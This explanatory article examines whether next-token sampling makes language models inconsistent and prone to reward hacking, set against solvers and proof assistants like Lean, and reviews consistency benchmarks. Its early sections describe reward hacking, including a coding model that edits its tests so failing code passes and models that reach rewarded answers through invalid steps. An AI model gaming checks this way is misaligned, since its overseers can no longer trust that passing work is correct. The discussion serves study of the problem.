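# Logical inconsistency and reward hacking in language models compared with formal symbolic systems

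## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. A formal symbolic system has a precise language and a fixed set of rules, and a conclusion counts only if the rules produce it. Software based on such systems checks mathematical proofs and computer programs. Language models make reasoning mistakes that formal systems seem designed to exclude, so researchers have tried using formal systems to constrain or check what the models write.

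Statements are logically inconsistent if they cannot all be true together, like "Anna is older than Ben" and "Ben is older than Anna". Reward hacking happens when a system trained or scored on a reward gets the reward without doing the job its developers intended. A standard example is a coding model that edits the tests so that a failing program passes them.

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) open the abstract of *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* by claiming that the way language models predict text "creates logical inconsistencies and reward hacking that formal symbolic systems avoid". To address this, they train a model to insert short pieces of code into its reasoning, which a logic program runs, and they report higher scores on six reasoning benchmarks. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025), a survey of checking methods, also credits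 symbolic verification with "correctness guarantees".

The claim contains four assertions, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. Generating text by sampling one token after another makes language models inconsistent.
2. The same process makes them hack rewards.
3. Formal systems have neither problem.
4. A language model gains the same protection when developers attach a formal layer to it, meaning a logic, a solver or a proof assistant that constrains or checks its output.

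The abstract's first sentence leaves the assertion about formal layers unspoken, but the rest of the paper depends on it.

Cao and colleagues argue that inconsistency arises because next-token generation favours whatever is likely at each point, and nothing in the procedure checks whether all the statements in a chain can be true together. Once written, a mistake becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest, so it spreads. They attribute reward hacking more to training. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can learn to reach correct answers by invalid steps.

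### How a language model produces text

The units of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are close to whole words, but words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a twelve-word German title by Einstein, including three in the word "Trägheit" (inertia).

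Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could follow. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. In the textbook's simplified example, the text is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The model gives "all" a probability of .44, "the" .33, "your" .15 and "that" .08. To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the new distribution gives "the" a probability of .77. Repeating the draw is called sampling, and it is the "stochastic" part of the process that Cao and colleagues blame.

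A setting known as temperature controls how random the draw is. The network first computes a raw score $u_i$ for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. The raw scores in the example are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. At $\tau = 1$ they give the probabilities above. Jurafsky and Martin work out the effect of other settings: "all" rises to .59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to .95 at 0.1, and at 10 it falls to .27, hardly more than an even share among four tokens.

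Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time instead of sampling, so the same model given the same text produces exactly the same continuation. Most applications sample because greedy output tends to be generic and repetitive. But greedy decoding helps clarify the claim because it shows that the two parts of "stochastic next-token prediction" are separable. The model still predicts one token at a time, but without randomness.

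### Reasoning steps and training by reward

Models do better on many problems if they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a practice called chain-of-thought reasoning. One of the textbook's examples has Albert buying two large pizzas of 16 slices and two small ones of 8 slices, and asks how many slices he eats if he finishes them all. A chain of thought runs: 2 × 16 = 32, 2 × 8 = 16, 32 + 16 = 48. Cao and colleagues write the probability of such an output as

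$$P(y, z \mid x) = P(y \mid z, x)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the steps, $z$ is the whole chain and $y$ is the answer. Each factor is the probability of a piece of text given the text before it. This probability doesn't measure whether a step follows logically from the steps before it, although a model trained on enough correct arithmetic will usually assign the valid step a high probability.

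The model learns these probabilities in training. In pretraining, it predicts the next token in enormous quantities of text, mostly from the web, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the network to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has preferred one. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's complete attempts at a task and makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Because there is no correct next token to copy, this training reinforces any method that earns a high score.

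The score needs a source. For some years the usual source was a reward model, a second network that had learned to imitate human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly published models, replaced it with a program that checks the result, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The checking program is a verifier: any program or model that decides whether an output meets the specification, the written or coded statement of what counts as success. In the plainest version, which *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out, software extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. The reward $R$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and training maximises its average:

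$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[R(o, y)\big]$$

In this formula, $q$ is a question, $y$ is its reference answer, and $o$ is an output sampled from the model $\pi_\theta$. Many versions subtract a penalty if the model differs too much from its initial version.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used this kind of reward to train the model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, where a simple rule could check it, and it earned a further reward for following the required format. During training, its responses grew longer as it wrote more reasoning before answering. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large training runs.

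Besides checks for mathematics, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists unit tests for code, proof checking for logic, database lookup for factual questions and match results for games. It argues that when a fixed program replaces a learned judge, the only remaining danger is an output that passes the check without being correct.

Checking only the answer also leaves the steps unexamined. Suppose a model writes that 2 × 16 = 30, that 2 × 8 = 18, and that Albert therefore eats 48 slices. Both multiplications are wrong, but the errors cancel, so the answer is right and the reward is 1. Cao and colleagues call it "reward hacking" when a model gets the right label without sound reasoning. Most researchers use the term more broadly, so that it also covers the coding model that rewrites its tests.

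### Formal systems

A formal system consists of a language, axioms, and rules of inference. A small puzzle from Cao and colleagues can show all three. Alice scores higher than Bob, Charlie scores lower than Alice, and Diana scores higher than Charlie, and the question is whether Bob or Diana scores higher. In their illustration, ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning leads to the answer Diana.

A language for the puzzle needs four names, the sign > and the word "not". One axiom and one rule are enough. The axiom is that nobody scores higher than themselves, written as not ($x > x$). The rule lets us infer $x > z$ from $x > y$ and $y > z$. A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying the rule to earlier lines. A program can check a proof by comparing patterns of symbols, without information about what a score is.

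The same rule and axiom can show that assumptions are inconsistent. Suppose the puzzle also assumed that Bob > Diana and Diana > Alice. Since Alice > Bob, the rule gives Alice > Diana, and applying it again gives Alice > Alice, which the axiom forbids. This derivation shows why the assumptions cannot all be true.

Rules are sound if they never lead from truths to a falsehood. Soundness depends on what the symbols stand for. The rule above is sound if > compares test scores, but not if it means "beat at tennis", because Alice can beat Bob, Bob can beat Charlie, and Charlie can beat Alice. A program that applies the rule would run the same way in either case.

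### Solvers

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints is satisfiable, meaning that all of them are true together in at least one possible situation, so nobody has to search for derivations by hand. The beginner's tutorial *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) starts with a riddle about ages. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. Given these two equations, the solver returns "sat" with the solution that Alice is 18 and Bob is 14. One exercise changes the 22 years to 20. The answer is then "unsat" because Bob would have to be thirteen and a third, and the ages must be whole numbers.

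Solvers are often used to check whether premises entail a conclusion, meaning that the conclusion is true in every situation where the premises are true. To test this, the user gives the solver the premises and the *negation* of the conclusion. Given "all humans are mortal", "Socrates is human" and "Socrates is not mortal", the solver returns "unsat" because no situation makes all three statements true. The premises therefore entail that Socrates is mortal.

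The puzzle about Bob and Diana shows why the two tests need to be kept separate. If a solver checks whether Diana > Bob is compatible with the premises, it returns "sat", perhaps with the scores Alice 4, Diana 3, Bob 2, Charlie 1. It also returns "sat" for the negation, since Alice 4, Bob 3, Diana 2, Charlie 1 also fits. The premises don't determine which of the two scores higher, so "Diana scores higher" is the wrong answer even though it contradicts nothing in the puzzle.

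Logic itself limits what solvers can do. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every set of assumptions and every conclusion, whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Solver designers therefore work with restricted kinds of problem that a program can always decide, and use rules of thumb for harder ones. Z3, the solver in Cao and colleagues' worked examples, has a third possible result for problems it cannot decide, which *Z3 API in Python* lists as "unknown". A solver also accepts only formulas, so a person or a machine must first turn the English puzzle into constraints. When a machine does this, the step is called autoformalisation.

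### Proof assistants

A solver looks for its own answer. A proof assistant mainly checks a proof that a person or another program supplies, and it can deal with mathematics far beyond what solvers can settle unaided. The best-known one today is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives a one-line example:

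`theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := rfl`

The statement is between the first colon and `:=`, and the proof follows. The proof here is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which asserts that both sides compute to the same value. Lean computes each side, gets 2 both times, and accepts the theorem. It would reject the theorem if the right side were 3.

Lean's kernel is the small program that finally accepts or rejects a proof. According to the Lean reference manual, it only checks proofs written in Lean's basic logical language. Users rarely write at that level. Instead, they call tactics, which are programs that fill in steps automatically, and each tactic has to give the kernel a complete proof. A faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot get a false one accepted as long as the kernel is correct. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) adds that users can export proofs and have other programs check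 them independently.

This arrangement suits language models well, because the kernel accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. A model can keep trying proofs until one passes, and the failed attempts use only computing time. The kernel does not check whether the stated theorem is the one that somebody wanted proved.

### Why the question matters in 2026

RLVR began as a small addition to training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, reports that the RLVR run in *Tulu 3* used about 10,000 prompts. By March 2026, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described RLVR as the dominant approach to training large reasoning models after pretraining. Developers now run such models as agents that edit code and operate software for long periods with little supervision. They often use a test suite to determine whether the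 work is finished, and no person reads every step.

Mathematics has moved the same way. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with the results fully formulated in Lean. The week before, Anthropic had put a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which "hardly caused a stir", according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). The post adds that AI now writes the Lean code, and that researchers have begun to use a Lean check as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had published related results hours before OpenAI's announcement, held one result back because its Lean verification had not finished.

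## What counts as logical inconsistency in a language model

Cao and colleagues begin with the claim that language models are inconsistent, but researchers use that word for at least five different faults, and a test for one can miss the others:

1. Contradictory statements cannot all be true together. An answer might put a meeting on Tuesday and, two paragraphs later, on Wednesday.
2. A step is invalid if the model presents it as following from premises that don't entail it.
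3. A false statement doesn't match the facts.
4. Probabilities can break the rules of probability. One rule is that P(A) + P(not A) = 1, so a forecast of 70% for rain and 50% for no rain breaks it.
5. Answers can change when only the wording of the question changes.

Most of these can occur alone. Suppose a model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, with 100% confidence, however the question is worded. The answer is false, but the model hasn't contradicted itself, made an invalid inference or broken a probability rule. The inference "Paris is in Europe and France is in Europe, so Paris is in France" is invalid, although every statement in it is true. The rain forecast breaks a probability rule without stating whether it will rain. And a model might give an essay a B when asked "What grade does this essay deserve?" and a C when asked "How would you grade this essay?" Both grades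 could be defensible, but it would be unfair for a student's grade to depend on the wording.

Contradiction is the exception, because at least one of two contradictory statements must be false. A contradiction therefore reveals an error even to a reader who doesn't know the right answer, although it doesn't show which statement is wrong. Finding no contradiction proves much less, as the Sydney example shows.

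*Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images as well as text, counts two conflicting claims in an answer as a contradiction only if they concern the same object under the same conditions and the answer withdraws neither. In its example, an answer identifies a bronze vessel as a *zun* but ends by calling it a *ding*, a different type. An answer that said "I first took this for a *zun*, but it is a *ding*" would not count as a contradiction, because it withdraws the first claim. The rule applies only to the final answer, so a model can try out and reject ideas in its reasoning without penalty.

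### Possible, probable and entailed

The puzzle about test scores shows how an invalid step can look like good reasoning. Alice beats Bob, Charlie is below Alice, and Diana beats Charlie. If there are no ties, exactly five orderings fit, from highest score to lowest:

- Alice, Bob, Diana, Charlie
- Alice, Diana, Bob, Charlie
- Alice, Diana, Charlie, Bob
- Diana, Alice, Bob, Charlie
- Diana, Alice, Charlie, Bob

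Diana beats Bob in four of them but not in the first, so "Diana scores higher than Bob" is satisfiable but not entailed.

The model in Cao and colleagues' illustration answered "Diana", and the list suggests why. If all orderings of the four people were equally likely before the clues, Diana would now have an 80% chance of beating Bob, so "Diana probably scores higher" would be a reasonable answer. The model's error was to present a likely conclusion as a proven one. A step that contradicts the premises is a worse error than one that merely doesn't follow from them, which affects how to read Cao and colleagues' finding that a solver disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with correct answers.

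People often reasonably draw conclusions that their premises don't entail. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", it is sensible to infer that Tweety flies, and to drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call this default reasoning. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models on 20 patterns of default reasoning. Several leading models handled many of the patterns well, but most models either failed to distinguish default inferences from deductive ones or treated "birds fly" as if it meant "all birds fly".

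Misreading "birds fly" in this way can create a contradiction where there is none. "All birds fly" and "penguins are birds that don't fly" cannot both be true if there are any penguins, but "birds fly" can still be true despite the exception. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has models write out intermediate steps, didn't help either. It lowered accuracy by about 11% on average among models that had scored above 75% without it.

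### Is consistency always owed?

Two old puzzles in philosophy give some reason to think that a reasonable speaker can sometimes assert a set of statements that cannot all be true.

David Makinson published the preface paradox in 1965. Suppose an author writes a book of 100 statements, each with a 99% chance of being true, and suppose the chances are independent. The probability that every statement is true is

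$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

so there is a 63% chance of at least one mistake. The author has excellent grounds for each statement, and also fairly good grounds for writing in the preface that the book contains an error. Yet the 100 statements and the preface cannot all be true, and a solver that received all 101 would return "unsat". *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) describes the attitude behind such a preface as "eminently rational", since the author has learnt from experience. A language model that writes a long factual answer and then warns that some of it may be wrong is in the same position.

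Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, shows how statements that seem reasonable to accept individually can be inconsistent together. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so it seems reasonable to accept, for each ticket, that it will lose. Together these statements imply that no ticket will win, which we know is false. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) concludes that inconsistency is a threat however high we set the probability required for acceptance. If we accept only statements with a probability above $t$, any lottery with more than $1/(1-t)$ tickets recreates the paradox. For a threshold of 99.99%, that means more than 10,000 tickets.

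One reply is to give up the conjunction rule, which says that anyone who accepts A and accepts B should also accept "A and B". There is nothing strange about a conjunction being less likely than its parts. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) points out that this always happens when the parts are independent and neither is certain or impossible. Even without independence, we know that

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \ge P(A) + P(B) - 1$$

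If two statements each have a probability of 99%, their conjunction has a probability of at least 98%, but with 100 such statements the guaranteed minimum is zero. In *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, Makinson (2012) accordingly treats conjunction as a "lossy" rule, unreliable under uncertainty but still of some use. Makinson also accepts that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and looks for criteria for when to keep them.

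*From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* warns that without logical closure, conclusions can depend too much on how someone writes the problem down. For example, whether a person accepts a claim might depend on whether it is written as one long sentence or two short ones.

Another reply, from Keith Lehrer and John Pollock, is to stop accepting that any particular ticket will lose. Under Pollock's principle of "collective defeat", roughly, if equally well-supported claims conflict as a group, we should accept none of them. But the same principle would stop the author from believing anything in the book. To avoid this, Pollock argued that the two cases differ because each losing ticket makes the others more likely to win, whereas one true statement in a book doesn't make the others more likely to be false. *Probabilistic Acceptance* reports Goodwin and Neufeld's objection that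 the paradox also arises in the many real state lotteries whose tickets are independent. Refusing to accept that a ticket will lose is also rather unnatural, since someone who buys one should carry on living as if it won't win.

We could instead accept likely statements only as long as they remain consistent with one another. In the lottery, we could then accept that tickets 1 to 999 will lose. Since one ticket must win, we would have to conclude that ticket 1,000 will win, which is absurd. *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* summarises David Poole's analysis that every theory has to sacrifice some attractive principle. Philosophers still disagree about which one. Martin Smith notes in a 2022 paper, listed in PhilArchive's *Results for 'The Preface Paradox'*, that familiar strategies for keeping the conjunction rule survive both paradoxes.

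The author can be 99% confident in each statement and 63% confident that at least one is wrong without breaking the rules of probability. The inconsistency appears only when the author asserts outright that each statement is true and that at least one is false. So requiring every large collection of fallible claims to be consistent seems too strict. The requirement is much more reasonable for the steps of a single proof or calculation, because the conclusion depends on all of them. In standard logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so deriving a conclusion from them does not show that it is true.

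Language models may not have beliefs, so norms of coherence may not apply to them. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that these norms apply to some models but not others. They also propose a way to measure the strength of a model's beliefs from its next-token probabilities.

### Do models make the conjunction mistake?

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, included the faulty conjunction step in a test of 29 models. In one version, the premises are that Savir will probably be at the party and that Ashwin probably will too, and the question is whether both probably will. The right answer is no, because if each independently has a 60% chance of coming, the chance that both come is only 36%.

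Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the inference in 99% of these cases and in 100% of cases in a second version, which has the same logic but describes one person doing two things. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rejection rate fell from 96% in the first version to 56% in the second, and Qwen3-14B's fell from 100% to 4%. The averages across all 29 models were 52% and 39%.

A high rejection rate can also come from a habit of answering no. GPT-5.4-mini rejected the faulty inference about 95% of the time. But the reverse inference, from "Savir and Ashwin will probably both come" to "Savir will probably come", is valid, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted it only 23% of the time. It accepted the matching conclusion about Ashwin 66% of the time. To correct for such habits, Hasan and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy on questions where the right answer is yes or on those where it is no, whichever was lower. Only nine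 models scored above 50%. They switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so these scores are for quick answers.

A changed answer to a reworded question is a fault only if the rewording kept the meaning. Sonnet 4.6 was right 79% of the time on questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", but 18% of the time when Hasan and colleagues used "not correct" and "not valid" instead. Some of this apparent inconsistency was due to the English wording, because, as they acknowledge, a question like "Is it not correct that Savir will come?" often invites agreement.

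### Rewording tests

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) tries to control for this by using rewordings with a known logical effect. Its benchmark has 350 families of five questions. In one family, the first question gives the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The second replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining", which means the same. The third asks whether it is *not* the case that the ground is *not* wet. The fourth asks whether the ground is not wet, which should flip the answer to no. The fifth puts the question in the passive, to check the effect of style alone.

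GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the starting questions correctly, but it got all five versions right in only 86.6% of families. GPT-5.4-mini had the same accuracy on the starting questions but got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. o4-mini, an older OpenAI model built for reasoning, had the highest rate, at 96.9%. Changes of style lowered accuracy only slightly. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.7% on the passive versions, but 84.6% on double negation and 72.4% on contrapositives.

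Gu and Chen call a family "consistent" only if all five answers are correct. A model that gave the same wrong answer every time would therefore count as inconsistent, so the score measures correctness as well as consistency. Requiring five correct answers also lowers the score even if every version is equally hard. A model with an independent 98.9% chance of getting each version right would answer all five versions correctly in only about 94.6% of families. GPT-5.4 scored below that, which is evidence that some rewordings are harder for it.

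Turning GPT-5.4's reasoning setting up to high left its total at exactly 86.6%, but the results for individual categories changed a great deal:

| Kind of question | Families fully correct, reasoning off | Families fully correct, reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic ("if", "and", "or") | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
| De Morgan's laws (negating "and" and "or") | 100% | 100% |
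| Quantifiers ("all", "some") | 92% | 20% |
| Several inferences in a row | 100% | 100% |
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |

Nested negation questions stack one negation on another, for example by asking whether it is false that cats aren't mammals. GPT-5.4 failed on half of these families with reasoning off, and reasoning nearly eliminated the problem. The collapse on quantifiers came from answering "Cannot be determined" too often. The model gave that answer to 119 of the 250 quantifier questions and was wrong each time. It made the opposite error in the puzzle about Diana, where it treated an open question as settled.

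The questions came from templates, and the researchers ran the test in April 2026 with random sampling turned off for every model that allowed it. The test therefore can't measure how often a model gives conflicting answers to the same question. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a November test of whether open-weight models detect contradictions, doesn't measure this either. It also doesn't establish whether models identify a contradiction in their reasoning but fail to mention it in the answer.

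### Negation tests

Newer models still have trouble with a single negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", and any city other than Madrid would be an acceptable answer. For the questions a model had originally answered correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version.

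The eight models repeated their first answer in 37% to 71% of these cases on average. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 40%. A model that answers "Madrid" to both questions has contradicted itself, and its second answer is false. The model had just given the right answer, so ignorance doesn't explain the error. In the six open-source models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident.

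But hardly anybody asks questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", and a reader might take the "not" for a typo. Yoon and colleagues filtered the questions for grammar and clear meaning, which removed 17% of them, but deliberately didn't require them to sound natural. GPT-5.6 Luna did the filtering and also judged the answers, including its own. In a sample of another model's answers, it agreed with the majority of three human annotators 96% of the time. So the counts of repeated answers are probably accurate, but they are weaker evidence of how often a model would contradict itself in ordinary use.

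Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, looked at next-token probabilities instead of answers. Their framework, ModelLog, writes down a logical relation that should hold between two or more predictions, and calculates how well the model's probabilities satisfy it. For instance, "dog" should be an acceptable next word after exactly one of "A Golden Retriever is a" and "A Golden Retriever is not a". If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that it is acceptable in each place, the probability that exactly one holds is

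$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q$$

A model passes if this comes to more than 0.5, the value for a model with no information.

$p$ and $q$ are difficult to obtain because many acceptable words share the probability at any point in a text. In one example, a small model gives "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and 0.00003 after "A computer is an". With these raw numbers the formula gives less than 0.01, a clear failure, even though the model correctly gives "airplane" a higher probability after "not". Richardson and colleagues rescale the numbers to 0.58 and 0.001 to allow for the many plausible alternatives, and the model then passes.

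Even with this correction, the twelve models in the main test passed only 16% to 23% of the negation examples. Larger models sometimes did worse on other relations. One of these relations requires that if "dog" is acceptable after "A Golden Retriever is a", "mammal" should be too. The smallest Gemma 3 model passed about 80% of tests like this, while one more than forty times its size passed 45%.

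Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models are worse reasoners. A fairly innocent explanation is that a well-informed writer is more likely to call a Golden Retriever a dog than a mammal, so a good model of text should give "dog" the higher probability. All twelve models were also base models, which had been pretrained but not trained to act as assistants, and the largest had 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). ModelLog measures something about what these models learn from text, but not what a current assistant would say if asked.

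### Probability tests

The simplest test of a model's probabilities is whether P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1, and the result depends on where the probabilities come from. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) took them from the first token of the answer. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.48 in the worst category of statement, usually because it was too low, and by about 0.11 in the best. The sum was no closer to 1 when the model was more confident. Jev, a specialised decision model, did much better, and its error fell from 0.14 on its least confident answers to 0.02 on its most confident.

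Models do better when they state a probability as part of an ordinary answer. Another basic rule is that "A and B" can't be more likely than A. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke this rule in 50 English items, while Mistral Large broke it in 10% of them.

The best evidence on recent models comes from October 2026. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven of them on the law of total probability, which says that a direct estimate should match the one obtained by splitting the question into cases. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and one of them, a newspaper, may be either careful or careless. The evidence implies a 25.8% chance that the newspaper is careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if it is and a 37.4% chance if it isn't, so the overall probability is

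$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 \approx 0.307$$

Potash asked each model for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation, so that the model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate differed from the model's own sum by less than 2 percentage points on average. The probabilities of the separate cases added up to almost exactly 1 for every model.

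Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings to separate broken probability rules from sensitivity to wording. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap between the two estimates, 0.26 in log-odds, or about 6.5 percentage points for a probability near 50%. GLM's gap came mostly from answers that varied with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap remained under every wording, and asking again would not remove it. These results rest on only 57 items, so the margins of error are wide. More reasoning didn't seem to help. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while three of the less coherent ones used between 4,400 and 7,200.

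Potash also had the correct probability for every item. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct estimates were, on average, within 0.08 of its own sums in log-odds, but 0.34 away from the correct values. Part of that error may come from items that gave the evidence only in words like "usually", which each model had to turn into a number. Within every model, the answers furthest from the model's own sums tended to be the least accurate. Incoherent probabilities are therefore a useful warning of error, though a coherent set can still be wrong.

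## Whether next-token prediction causes the inconsistency

Cao and colleagues write that a language model's "probabilistic decoding process lacks inherent mechanisms to ensure consistency". Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- The software draws each token at random.
- Nothing in the procedure checks whether the text as a whole is consistent.
- Therefore, the model contradicts itself.

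Both premises are true of an ordinary language model that samples its output and has no program checking it. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the model may assign zero probability to contradictions.

### A random model that never contradicts itself

Suppose a model can only say "yes" or "no", and a user asks it the same question twice in one conversation. It first says "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. The second time, it always repeats its first answer. Only two conversations are then possible:

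$$P(\text{yes, yes}) = 0.7 \times 1 = 0.7 \qquad P(\text{no, no}) = 0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$$

The software draws both tokens from next-token distributions, and no program checks the result, yet the model never contradicts itself. However, if two people ask the question in separate conversations, they get different answers with probability

$$0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$$

Consistency therefore has different causes within a conversation and across conversations. Within a conversation, the model can use its earlier answers, so consistency depends on whether its probabilities take them into account. Across conversations, the model has no access to the other answer, so the random draw does cause the disagreement. That can be a serious problem. If a shop's chatbot tells 70% of customers that an item is refundable and 30% that it isn't, it will mislead some of them even though none of them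 sees a contradiction. But Cao and colleagues are concerned with chains of reasoning, where all the steps are in the same text.

The toy model illustrates a general fact. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that for any distribution over texts, some next-token predictor can reproduce it. This includes a distribution that gives every inconsistent text a probability of zero. Among texts with the same opening, the predictor gives each possible next token the fraction of their total probability that belongs to texts continuing with that token. If a token would make a contradiction unavoidable, every text that continues with it has probability zero, so the predictor never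 generates that token.

Real networks can't quite do this, because the formula that turns raw scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary fine-tuning can therefore make a forbidden token rare but never impossible. But the remaining probability can be tiny. In the toy model, if the raw score for repeating "yes" were 20 higher than the score for "no", the chance of a contradiction would be about two in a billion. Many applications also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one.

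The chain rule shows only that randomly sampling text one token at a time is compatible with consistency. A network of realistic size may still be unable to compute the right probabilities, or training may not find them.

### Removing the randomness

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, would make the toy model say "yes" to everybody, so the 42% disagreement would disappear. But if a model wrongly gave "no" the higher probability after it had said "yes", greedy decoding would make it contradict itself every time, whereas sampling would sometimes avoid the mistake.

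Experiments show that models still make many errors without randomness. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, used greedy decoding for every run on three fairly small open models. They got between 60% and 95% of mathematics problems wrong when they had to answer without writing out any steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on long sums and found that changing the temperature didn't affect the trends in their results. These studies measured wrong answers rather than contradictions, but Gu and Chen found failures on reworded questions even though they turned sampling off wherever the model allowed it.

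Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. Suppose a story opens with "Anna" 60% of the time and "Ben" 40% of the time. Two endings are equally likely after "Anna", so each of those stories has a probability of 0.3. Only one ending is possible after "Ben", so that story has a probability of 0.4. Greedy decoding starts with "Anna" and misses the most probable story. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes the general problem that finding the best complete text can be hard even when computing one next-token distribution is easy.

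Randomness doesn't prevent a procedure from being exact, either. Quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list, often chooses at random which item to compare with the others. The choice affects how long the sorting takes, but the list always ends up in the right order. Kim and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. Their program samples a complete text, checks whether it satisfies a constraint, and starts again if it doesn't, so every text it returns satisfies the constraint. If one text in 20 passes, the program needs 20 attempts on average, so they first train the model to produce acceptable texts more often. Every output met its constraint in their tests, which included texts that had to contain particular strings and stories that had to open negatively and end positively.

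This method checks the whole text, which gives some support to the idea behind Cao and colleagues' second premise. A reliable check is one way to get consistency, but the toy model is consistent without one. Cao and colleagues' proposed system also still generates its reasoning token by token. The solver's results are added to the text that the model continues, which changes the token probabilities but not how tokens are drawn from them.

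### What the training text and the objective teach

If sampling isn't the main cause, part of the reason the probabilities are wrong may be that people disagree. If 70% of the writers in the training text answer "yes" to some question, an accurate predictor of that text should answer "yes" about 70% of the time. Most writers don't contradict themselves on the same page, so an ideal predictor would then keep to the answer it had given. But web pages contain slips, quotations from opponents, and comment threads where the next person disagrees, so a model that predicts them accurately must assign some probability to a contradiction. It is hard to say how much of the inconsistency in current models comes from this.

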